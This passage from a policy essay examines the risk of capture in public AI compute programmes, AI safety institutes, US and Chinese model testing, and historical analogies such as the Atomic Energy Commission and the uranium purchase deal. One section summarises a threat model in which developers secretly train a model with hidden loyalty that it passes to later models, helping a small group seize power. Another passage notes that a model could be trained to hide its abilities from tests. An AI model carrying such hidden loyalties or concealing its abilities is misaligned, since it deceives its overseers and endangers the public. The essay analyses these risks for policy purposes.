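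This is strong evidence of dependence and of benefit to Nvidia, but the evidence of capture is weaker. Saari and Wu warn of "vendor capture", but they studied mainly private cloud companies, used public information, and describe their sample as exploratory. They show why Nvidia would want to influence European policy and how it has built relationships that could help, but not that it persuaded officials to buy its chips when others would have served researchers better. The handover problem may also shrink, since Germany's HammerHAI factory plans to let users run models as well as train them.

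Saari and Wu advise governments to buy from several chipmakers and to choose slightly older chips, which are much cheaper than the newest. Buying from several suppliers would reduce dependence even if Nvidia has done nothing improper. However, researchers would need help to move their code, and some would get slower machines.

### What usage data could reveal

NAIRR publishes the title, summary, lead researcher and allocated resources of each successful project. Outsiders can see from this which subjects get compute, but not which proposals failed or how the matching committee changed the successful ones. To find out whether donors skew the choice of projects, they would also need each proposal's review score, the hours requested, granted and used, and a record of any objection by a provider.

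Comparing donated machines with government ones would be the most informative check on whether donors block criticism. Suppose reviewers give similar scores to two groups of proposals, one that looks for faults in donors' products and one that doesn't. Both groups get 80% of the hours they request on government machines, but on donated machines the fault-finding projects get 40% while the others still get 80%. The difference could have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of the particular systems that fault-finding projects need, but the donors would have to explain it. If both groups got 80% on both kinds of machine, the suspicion that donors were blocking criticism would be much weaker.

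Such data would still miss researchers who never applied because they expected a donor to object. NAIRR could publish how many applicants ask to hide their proposals from companies, and survey them about why, to get some idea of how common this is. To measure lock-in, it could ask former users a year later which chips and cloud services they are paying for, and compare those who used donated Nvidia or Microsoft systems with similar researchers who used something else.

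## How governments can turn safety bodies and redirected compute to narrow ends

A government can change the aims of public research without any company's help, as the US government seems to have done when AI safety disappeared from NAIRR's list of focus areas. It writes a safety body's mandate and controls the body's staff and budget. It can also keep its rules for testing models secret, use export controls to restrict who may use a model, and reward or punish companies through its purchases.

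Using these powers isn't capture in itself, because elected governments are supposed to set priorities and some security work has to be secret. Officials are more likely to be serving a narrow interest when their action poorly matches the reason they give for it, or when they treat one company more harshly than others that pose the same risk.

### New mandates for the British and American institutes

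Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of an international summit in November 2023. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on national security threats and crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

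The institute kept testing frontier models. In 2026 it helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It also launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, so the change mainly hurt people who wanted it to study bias. Kyle made the change openly and for a legitimate security aim. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with a company its institute tests, but there is no sign that this affected the tests.

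The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of past censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules it considered unnecessarily burdensome for American companies. *Wired* had reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness, and asked them to prioritise economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias".

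In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security, and more often repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. These results are useful to potential users and may well be right. But part of CAISI's new mandate is to help American companies compete, which gives it a reason to look for faults mainly in foreign models. As with industry funding, the choice of what to test can mislead the public even if every test is done honestly. Nobody has shown, however, that CAISI suppressed or distorted a finding about an American model.

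A shortage of staff or money can limit a safety body as effectively as a narrow mandate. The US institute's first director left in February 2025, and news outlets reported that its parent agency was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff, a serious threat to an organisation barely a year old. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call on Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That would pay for less than a day of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its recent rate of spending.

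### The unpublished rules for testing frontier models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which national security agencies build classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks for access to those models for up to 30 days before their developers release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the NSA's mistakes, and that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

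The White House finished a framework for putting the order into practice by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It previewed the framework to selected technology companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenched the biggest companies (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

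The order's stated purpose is to promote innovation and security, and there is a good security reason to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the government most. But that reason hardly applies to the rules for qualifying as a trusted partner. Companies that have seen the framework can plan their releases around it, while their smaller rivals have to guess. This gives incumbents an advantage, but there is no evidence that officials intended it or that the companies asked for it.

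The government may also be doing more than the order describes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and calls the arrangement "like a secret regulatory regime". In July, two anonymous sources said that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. If the sources are right, officials can give a valuable advantage to companies they favour, and the public cannot check which ones.

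### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's treatment of Anthropic is the strongest evidence of a punitive motive. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also prohibited defence contractors from using its models in government work (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

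The Pentagon's stated concern about relying on a supplier that restricts lawful military uses is reasonable, and a government that dislikes a company's terms can buy from another. But designating Anthropic a security risk goes well beyond choosing another supplier. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation in March, saying the government was free not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public, DW reported.

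In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it reviewed the case, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). In August a judge again ruled against the Pentagon's blacklisting, but a separate designation under another statute remained in dispute (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). A Pentagon official later said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). Lin's findings support the suspicion that officials used procurement to punish a critic, but the courts have not settled the question.

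### The order that shut down two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

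An administration official said the government acted because another company had claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and Anthropic had refused to pause the release (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). IAPP attributed the claim to Amazon, which sells competing models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so the claim doesn't look like a simple attack by a rival. A senior official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

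Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Tom's Hardware cited a report that officials also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the bypass.

The government had a plausible security concern, since Anthropic itself had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. But the order was poorly matched to that concern, because it shut out British customers and Anthropic's foreign researchers while models that Anthropic says had similar abilities stayed available. It also came soon after an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

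Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, wrote that he couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and it lifted the controls after 18 days. Both are reasons to doubt that it was punishing Anthropic.

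Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with stricter cybersecurity filters and promised the government early access to future models. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but it was unclear which changes had satisfied the department. The available evidence doesn't show whether the order was mainly a security measure or a way to discipline Anthropic. Either way, officials withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people without publishing the evidence against it.

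### The reported request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported a request to pause and wrote that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research. The NSA has disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

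Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, they said they test models' cryptographic abilities before release to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time to act (Anthropic, 2026). A pause would therefore have stopped some safety research. The companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They restricted access to their findings and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

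The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. A weakness that only the NSA and a few cleared researchers know about is valuable to it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had secretly worked to weaken public encryption standards.

In this case, however, the NSA publicly urged organisations to move quickly to new encryption standards that don't have the weaknesses. It would have had little reason to do that if it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses. If it did ask for a pause, the evidence mostly supports a legitimate security aim. It would be more worrying if the NSA had a lasting role in deciding who could study cryptography, since it could then keep embarrassing or useful discoveries to itself.

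### Political control in China's safety rules

China's safety rules openly protect the ruling party. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets tests for compliance. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and the first group covers violations of those values. A company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It must also have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

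Other risks on the list, such as discrimination and privacy violations, would also concern regulators in a democracy. But a model could fail the tests by answering a political question truthfully. This is a documented case of a government using safety tests to protect its own power, though "capture" may be the wrong word for it. The state wrote the political requirements into the rules from the start, so the party did not have to take over an independent safety regime.

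The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state-backed research bodies, and it began work in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China in international discussions and had no clear role in testing models at home. Several of the scientists behind it are seriously concerned about catastrophic risks. The state's support gives them influence, but they would find it hard to publish a conclusion that the leadership strongly disliked.

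### If a government set companies' compute shares

No US law lets the government decide how AI companies divide their compute. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to prepare for something similar by writing guidelines for moving staff and compute away from automated AI research once the risk passes a threshold. These resources would go to safety research, making society more resilient, and spreading the benefits of existing AI. These aims are sensible but so broad that whoever interpreted them could direct enormous resources.

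The military would have a strong claim on redirected compute. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has a large enough lead to cap capability research, with about nine times as much AI compute as China. It could use the remaining compute to run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get extra compute. If the government reserved a fifth of that extra compute for defence, a company the size of OpenAI in 2025 would give the armed forces about 109,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's entire capacity in 2023.

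That might be a good use of the chips in a dangerous world, but the public could not easily judge whether it was. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish descriptions of randomly chosen projects, but a government would presumably keep classified ones off the list.

A military exemption could also weaken the cap. Suppose a company has to cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%, but may use another 10% to develop more capable models for the armed forces. Capability research would then use 29% of its compute. By Gan's square-root rule, that research would run at 67% of its old pace instead of 54%, and civilian products would probably benefit from what the company learned from the military work.

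A government could favour a company by waiving the 19% cap for it. If two companies had the same compute, the exempt one would do capability research about 1.8 times as fast as the capped one. The government could defend the waiver by citing secret military needs, and the other company would struggle to prove favouritism. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests that officials might not treat companies equally.

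A ruling party could also reserve compute for its own projects, for example by labeling the surveillance of opponents or a propaganda campaign as work on social resilience. Nobody has documented a government redirecting a company's compute in this way, so the risk remains hypothetical. It is greater if officials can approve uses case by case than if the law sets one public limit for every large company.

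### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger. People who seize power have always needed many others to help them, including soldiers and officials. Those helpers can refuse, which has protected many countries from would-be dictators. If AI could do most of their work, a small group would need far less human help to seize power.

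Davidson and colleagues see three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law. A few developers could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass on its hidden loyalty if it helped build later ones. Or a group of company executives, government leaders or both could have exclusive use of AI far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

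Control of compute matters because it determines how many copies of a model someone can run. A cap on capability research could reduce the danger by keeping any one company from getting far ahead, but could increase it if a government used the cap to reserve the newest models and most of the freed chips for a few agencies.

The argument depends on AI that is considerably more capable than today's, especially in the physical world. A coup would still need people or robots to hold buildings and maintain weapons, and rival companies, courts and foreign governments would probably resist. No such coup has happened, so there are no past cases to use in estimating the odds. But AI would only have to replace enough of the people whose refusal would otherwise stop the coup.

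The dispute over Claude illustrates part of this. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are two areas where AI could replace people who might refuse an order. Anthropic's restrictions on these uses are therefore a possible check on abuse, although the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for lawful purposes is not evidence that anybody was planning a coup. But a company's refusal is a weak check, because the government can buy from a competitor. Many people would also reasonably object to a private company deciding what an elected government's armed forces may do.

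### One national project or several companies

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI projects into one national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI with human-level general abilities. The commission wanted to beat China, but a merger could also help with safety. Companies that no longer had to race one another could slow down when they found a problem and share their safety research. The government could protect one project from spies better than it could protect several, and elected leaders would be responsible for it.

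In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies watch one another, hire one another's dissatisfied staff and give customers alternatives. A single project would remove these checks and put the best AI under a few people, probably behind heavy secrecy. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how it would affect security and the AI race. It might not slow the race, since a large government effort could alarm China into spending more.

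Concentration of power seems to be the strongest objection to a merger, because it would be the hardest to reverse. A later government could reorganise a project that proved slow or insecure, but leaders with exclusive control of very powerful AI might be able to keep that government from taking office. The case for a merger would be stronger if companies were about to lose control of their models and nothing less drastic could prevent that.

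### The case for giving governments power

Any government with enough power to restrain AI companies could also abuse that power. Fist and colleagues argue that "only democratically accountable leaders possess the legitimacy and power" to coordinate a large shift of resources. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk antitrust suits, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful rivals. OpenAI faced no legal penalty when it reportedly failed to deliver the compute it had promised its Superalignment team, and the White House Accord is also voluntary.

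Governments also have knowledge and legal powers that outside evaluators lack. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test the most advanced models for dangerous cyber abilities, and he calls its recent involvement "smart, proactive thinking". An evaluator such as METR can examine a model only if the company allows it, while a government with the right law could require access.

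Even after losing access to its own models, Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic has an interest in rules that make the government more predictable, but so do its rivals and customers.

Officials who lack a specific power to block dangerous AI models may still intervene using other laws. In June 2026 the administration had no law designed for this purpose, so it used export controls, which gave it wide discretion and forced Anthropic to cut off customers who posed no obvious risk. A narrower power with published criteria and a right of appeal would have let the government act on a real danger while making it harder to use safety as a pretext for punishing a company.

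## Lessons from nuclear energy, weapons uranium and the semiconductor consortium

The US government has previously run public technology programmes through organisations with conflicting interests. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety. The US Enrichment Corporation (USEC) bought uranium from dismantled Russian weapons while selling its own competing fuel. Sematech, a consortium of chipmakers, spent federal money on research that its members helped to choose.

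### A commission that promoted and regulated nuclear power

The AEC had to encourage a nuclear power industry and also protect the public from it. Doing both became harder when orders for new reactors rose from four in 1965 to 31 in 1967. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The new reactors were also much bigger than any that utilities had run.

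Bigger reactors brought a new danger. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel might melt through the containment building, which engineers had relied on to hold in radioactivity if everything else failed. Safety then depended on emergency cooling systems that would quickly pump water into the core, and few experiments had been done on those systems.

In 1966 the AEC set up a task force to study the problem. Besides its chairman, William Ergen, it had six members from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Ergen warned that a report by this group might be "too optimistic". Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom*, a history available from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the industry members tried to avoid casting doubt on existing reactors and how the AEC asked for more reassuring language. Even so, the report,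 published in October 1967, was the first official public acknowledgement that a meltdown could breach containment.

The AEC planned to study such accidents with an experimental reactor in Idaho. But it took money from that project, and from other safety research on existing types of reactor, to develop breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. It did so despite complaints from its own regulatory staff and safety advisers. The AEC is documented to have moved safety resources to a technology it wanted to build, but nobody has established that OpenAI did the same with the compute it promised its Superalignment team.

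In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests in which they heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict what would happen in an accident. They didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed from a real one in other ways.

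AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg asked for more money for safety research, but the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities and the same committee were pressing for faster licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. Opponents of several planned reactors could have used the results.

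No company had to ask for this secrecy. Seaborg considered the breeder "a priority national goal" that could provide almost unlimited energy, so the AEC's leaders may well have believed they were serving the public. But by hiding evidence about the risk, the AEC kept Congress from weighing it against that goal. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could face a similar temptation because it both tests AI models and is supposed to help American companies compete.

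The AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 to July 1973 and announced new requirements that December. By then both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an energy research agency began work on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

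The AEC's double role doesn't explain every decision its critics disliked. Walker found that its promotional divisions did not interfere directly in licensing, although their views inevitably influenced the regulators. The regulators also rejected General Electric's suggestion that better emergency cooling might justify relaxing other safeguards. They were slower than the AEC's safety advisers to demand improvements, but Walker attributes this mainly to a technical disagreement about how far good engineering could make up for building a reactor near a city. Separate agencies could have had the same disagreement.

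### Civilian uses for nuclear explosives

The AEC also looked for peaceful uses for nuclear explosives through Project Plowshare. The programme studied whether industry could use them practically and economically, for instance to dig canals or release natural gas (Department of Energy, *Plowshare Program*). Many of the ideas came from the AEC's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. In 1958 its director, Edward Teller, promoted a plan to blast out a harbour at Cape Thompson, Alaska (Engineering News-Record, *Project Plowshare*). By 1960 the plan called for five nuclear explosions, the largest of 200 kilotons. The AEC cancelled it after several years of environmental studies and delays.

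The United States carried out 27 Plowshare tests between December 1961 and May 1973. The Department of Energy describes 15 of them as experiments to develop the explosives themselves, mostly to make them better suited to excavation. The designs were very similar to those of weapons, so the Atomic Energy Commission kept them secret. The similarity doesn't prove that Plowshare helped the weapons programme, but the secrecy kept outsiders from checking. AI safety research that also makes models more capable raises the same difficulty.

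The most promising use was breaking up rock to release natural gas, which the AEC tried three times with energy companies. These experiments had cost about $82 million by 1974, and officials estimated that 25 years of gas production would recover only 15% to 40% of that. People also worried about radioactive gas, and companies were developing other ways to fracture rock. The Department of Energy dates the programme's end to fiscal year 1975, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* dates it to 1977.

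There is little sign that companies captured Plowshare. The Livermore laboratory had the clearest interest in it, and lobbied for bigger budgets and looked for problems that its explosives could solve. An AI company with chips to redirect might likewise propose public projects that need a lot of compute, even where a cheaper method would do. Officials can guard against this by comparing each project with the best alternative, as they eventually did with the gas experiments.

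### Turning weapons uranium into reactor fuel

In October 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union broke up, Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that the United States buy the uranium in Soviet nuclear weapons. The American and Russian governments signed an agreement in February 1993. Russia would take 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, in which over 90% of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, and dilute it to the 3% to 5% that power stations use. The United States would buy the diluted uranium over 20 years for an expected $12 billion. The agreement was meant to keep the uranium from terrorists and other governments at no cost to American taxpayers, because utilities would buy the fuel.

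The US government chose USEC as its agent. Congress had created USEC in 1992 as a government-owned company to take over the government's business of enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235), and intended to sell the company to private investors. USEC would therefore buy and resell Russian fuel that competed with what it made in its own two plants.

*The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (Falkenrath, 1996) explained the conflict more than two years before the sale. The industry measures enrichment in "separative work units". USEC could produce a unit for about $60, but the United States had agreed to pay Russia $82. Because world demand was flat, each unit that USEC imported replaced one it could have made and reduced its profit by about $22. Ten tonnes of weapons uranium contain 1.8 million units, so importing them would reduce USEC's profit by about $40 million, and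 importing the planned 30 tonnes a year would reduce it by about $119 million a year.

USEC's payments also went to a foreign competitor. Falkenrath blamed the officials who had chosen USEC as sole agent, not the company, which was behaving like any other business. He hoped the government would keep ownership of USEC and instruct it to accept lower profits.

Public ownership was not enough without supervision, however. In the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* (1998), Neff describes a meeting in July 1996 at which Russia asked USEC to buy fuel from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium the next year instead of 10. USEC offered to take 12. It then asked American officials to approve 12 without telling them that Russia had offered more. The government still owned USEC at the time. (The two sides later agreed on 18 tonnes.)

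Neff calculated that USEC's profits would roughly triple if the agreement collapsed. In May 1998 he warned officials that the government had also given USEC large stocks of natural uranium, and that selling them would lower the price Russia could get for its own. Senator Pete Domenici, who had co-written the privatisation law, and Yevgeny Adamov, Russia's atomic energy minister, also sent warnings. The government still sold the company in July, raising about $1.9 billion for the Treasury.

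USEC paid Russia only for the enrichment, about two-thirds of the fuel's value. For the rest, it gave Russia an equal amount of natural uranium to sell. But the United States and Europe restricted Russian sales, and prices were falling. Russia stopped deliveries three times because it could not sell this uranium at an acceptable price. In October 1998 Congress provided $325 million to buy some of the unsold uranium. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compares how much uranium Russia was due to dilute with how much it diluted.

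| Year | Planned (tonnes) | Diluted (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 |
| Total | 94 | 74.8 |

USEC was only partly responsible for the shortfall. Early problems with Russian equipment caused about 3.9 tonnes of it, and Russia's decisions to halt deliveries caused most of the rest. USEC's sales of natural uranium probably made the price problem worse, but mining officials GAO cites disagreed about how much, since other cheap uranium was on the market.

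In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as agent unless the government paid it $200 million. Its chief executive, William Timbers, complained that it should not have to "subsidize national security", according to The Nation's *Insider Enrichment*. GAO found that USEC was still making money on the Russian fuel, but less than it had expected. The energy secretary told the company that its true need might be "much lower, or zero".

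The government was badly prepared for the threat. A 1998 presidential order had required an oversight committee to establish a procedure for replacing USEC, but the committee had none. It also kept no minutes, and an Energy Department official told GAO that the committee lacked the information to check the company's claims. Still, officials interviewed other companies that might take over, and in December USEC decided to stay without the $200 million.

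The argument then moved to the price of future deliveries. Neff, in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* (2001), calculated that under USEC's proposed terms the company would pay Russia about $73 a unit for enrichment that it could resell for $105. Philip Sewell, a senior vice president at USEC, answered in *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* that Neff had left out the costs of transport and of holding stocks in case Russia stopped deliveries again. Sewell insisted that the company's interests and the nation's were "aligned". Neither man was neutral, since the agreement had been Neff's idea and, by Neff's account, Sewell had negotiated the first contract for the Energy Department a few months before joining USEC.

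The agreement eventually succeeded. The last shipment reached Baltimore on December 10, 2013, and Russia had by then diluted all 500 tonnes, the equivalent of about 20,000 weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) reports that, over its life, the programme supplied about a third of the enrichment needed for American reactor fuel. Officials had told GAO in 2000 that USEC was performing satisfactorily because it accepted shipments and paid for them on time.

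The conflict of interest is well documented and contributed to delays and public expense. But the main goal was met on schedule, so this was weak capture at most. The officials who pushed the privatisation through despite the warnings seem more at fault than USEC, because they put the proceeds of the sale ahead of the agreement's security purpose.

### The semiconductor consortium

Fourteen American chipmakers founded Sematech in 1987, after Japanese companies had taken a growing share of the market. It aimed to improve how American companies manufactured chips. The Defense Department paid just under half of Sematech's annual budget of about $200 million. The members paid the rest and lent Sematech more than half of its 400 technical staff, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996).

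Smaller companies complained that Sematech favoured big ones. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million would pay 2%, while one with $5 billion would pay 0.3%. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies said they could not afford the fee, or could not spare their best engineers for a year or more. Even if they had joined, they might have had little influence over the research.

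Companies that developed manufacturing equipment with Sematech's help initially had to wait a year before selling it to non-members. Sematech suspended this rule in 1991 after strong criticism, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. This is good evidence that a partly public programme gave its members an advantage over their rivals. But companies would have had less reason to pay for the research if everyone had received the results at once.

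Three of the founders were unhappy too. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that Sematech had begun giving money to equipment makers instead of developing ways to make more advanced chips. Sematech's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. The change probably helped non-members, who could eventually buy the better equipment. A consortium that depends on its members' money can therefore lose their support when more of the benefits go to non-members.

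Irwin and Klenow tested whether the subsidy had led to more research. Companies may do too little research if their rivals can easily copy the results. If Sematech had solved that problem, its members should have spent more on research, which would be a good reason for public funding. If it had only saved them from duplicating one another's work, they should have spent less, and they would have had reason to cooperate without a subsidy.

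The study used data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 companies, including six founding members. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced a company's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or about $300 million a year across the members in the sample. The government's $100 million would have made up only a third of that. The members may have learned as much for less money, but then the public helped pay for savings they could have made anyway.

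These figures are uncertain. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study didn't capture, and the results for productivity were too imprecise to be useful. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) describes the effect on research spending as small and only marginally statistically significant. GAO concluded in 1992 that Sematech had shown such a consortium could help an industry while spending public money appropriately, and Intel believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better manufacturing. However, neither Irwin and Klenow nor another study that the National Academies reviewed estimated the overall return to the public.

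In 1994 Sematech announced that it would do without the Defense Department's subsidy after fiscal year 1997.

A public programme that pays for AI safety research could also replace private spending. Suppose a company uses 6% of its compute for safety research, and the government pays for another 3%. If the company then cuts its own share to 4%, the total rises by only one percentage point. An auditor who looked only at the subsidised projects would find all the promised research and miss the cut.

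### How compute differs from uranium and satellite signals

Redirected compute resembles the uranium agreement in some important ways. USEC earned less when it bought more Russian fuel, and an AI company may expect to earn less if it moves chips away from capability research. In both cases the government also depends on the company for information. But uranium is easier to measure, because inspectors can weigh it and test how much uranium-235 it contains, while deciding whether an experiment counts as safety research requires judgment. Even so, American officials had no access to the sites where Russia dismantled its weapons, so in 2000 they could not fully confirm where the uranium had come from.

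Compute is also much easier than uranium to switch between uses. Diluted uranium can't go back into a weapon unless somebody enriches it again. If the agreement had collapsed in late 2000, the roughly 103 tonnes that Russia had already diluted would have been a lasting gain. If a cap on capability research collapsed, the public would keep the time gained and any safety findings, but the redirected chips could go back to capability research.

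An AI company can also cooperate more easily because it can switch its chips to other uses. USEC's plants could do little except enrich uranium, so Russian imports left them underused, and in 2001 the company stopped enrichment at one of them. An AI company can still earn money from its freed chips. It may also have more bargaining power than USEC had, because the government could look for another company to buy Russian uranium but can't easily replace a company that owns the chips.

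The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a useful contrast because the government controlled it directly. The US Air Force began developing GPS for the military in the early 1970s. Until 2000 the government deliberately limited the accuracy of civilian GPS to about the length of a football field, as Porteous and Kaplan (2026) explain in *GPS and the Limits of Control*. Civilian GPS is now accurate to within three to five metres and has billions of users.

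GPS signals don't weaken as more people use them, so the government could improve civilian accuracy without taking anything away from military users. Compute has to be divided among users, so companies and officials will have reasons to influence who gets it.

The cap that Larsen and Dean propose would also leave less time to correct mistakes. It would gain only about a year, while the uranium agreement lasted 20 years, long enough to recover from several interruptions. Almost four years passed between the troubling tests in Idaho and the opening of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If a government took as long to correct a badly designed cap as it took to split the AEC, the extra year would be over long before the correction came.

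## Safeguards for research money and evaluators

Governments can take years to correct a badly designed programme, so it helps to build in safeguards from the start. Anyone who pays for research or an evaluation can influence the findings by choosing who does the work, setting their pay, controlling the evidence, editing the report or offering its author a job. Most safeguards block only one of these methods. The strongest test of blocking several at once comes from pollution control in India.

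### Random auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor. A firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

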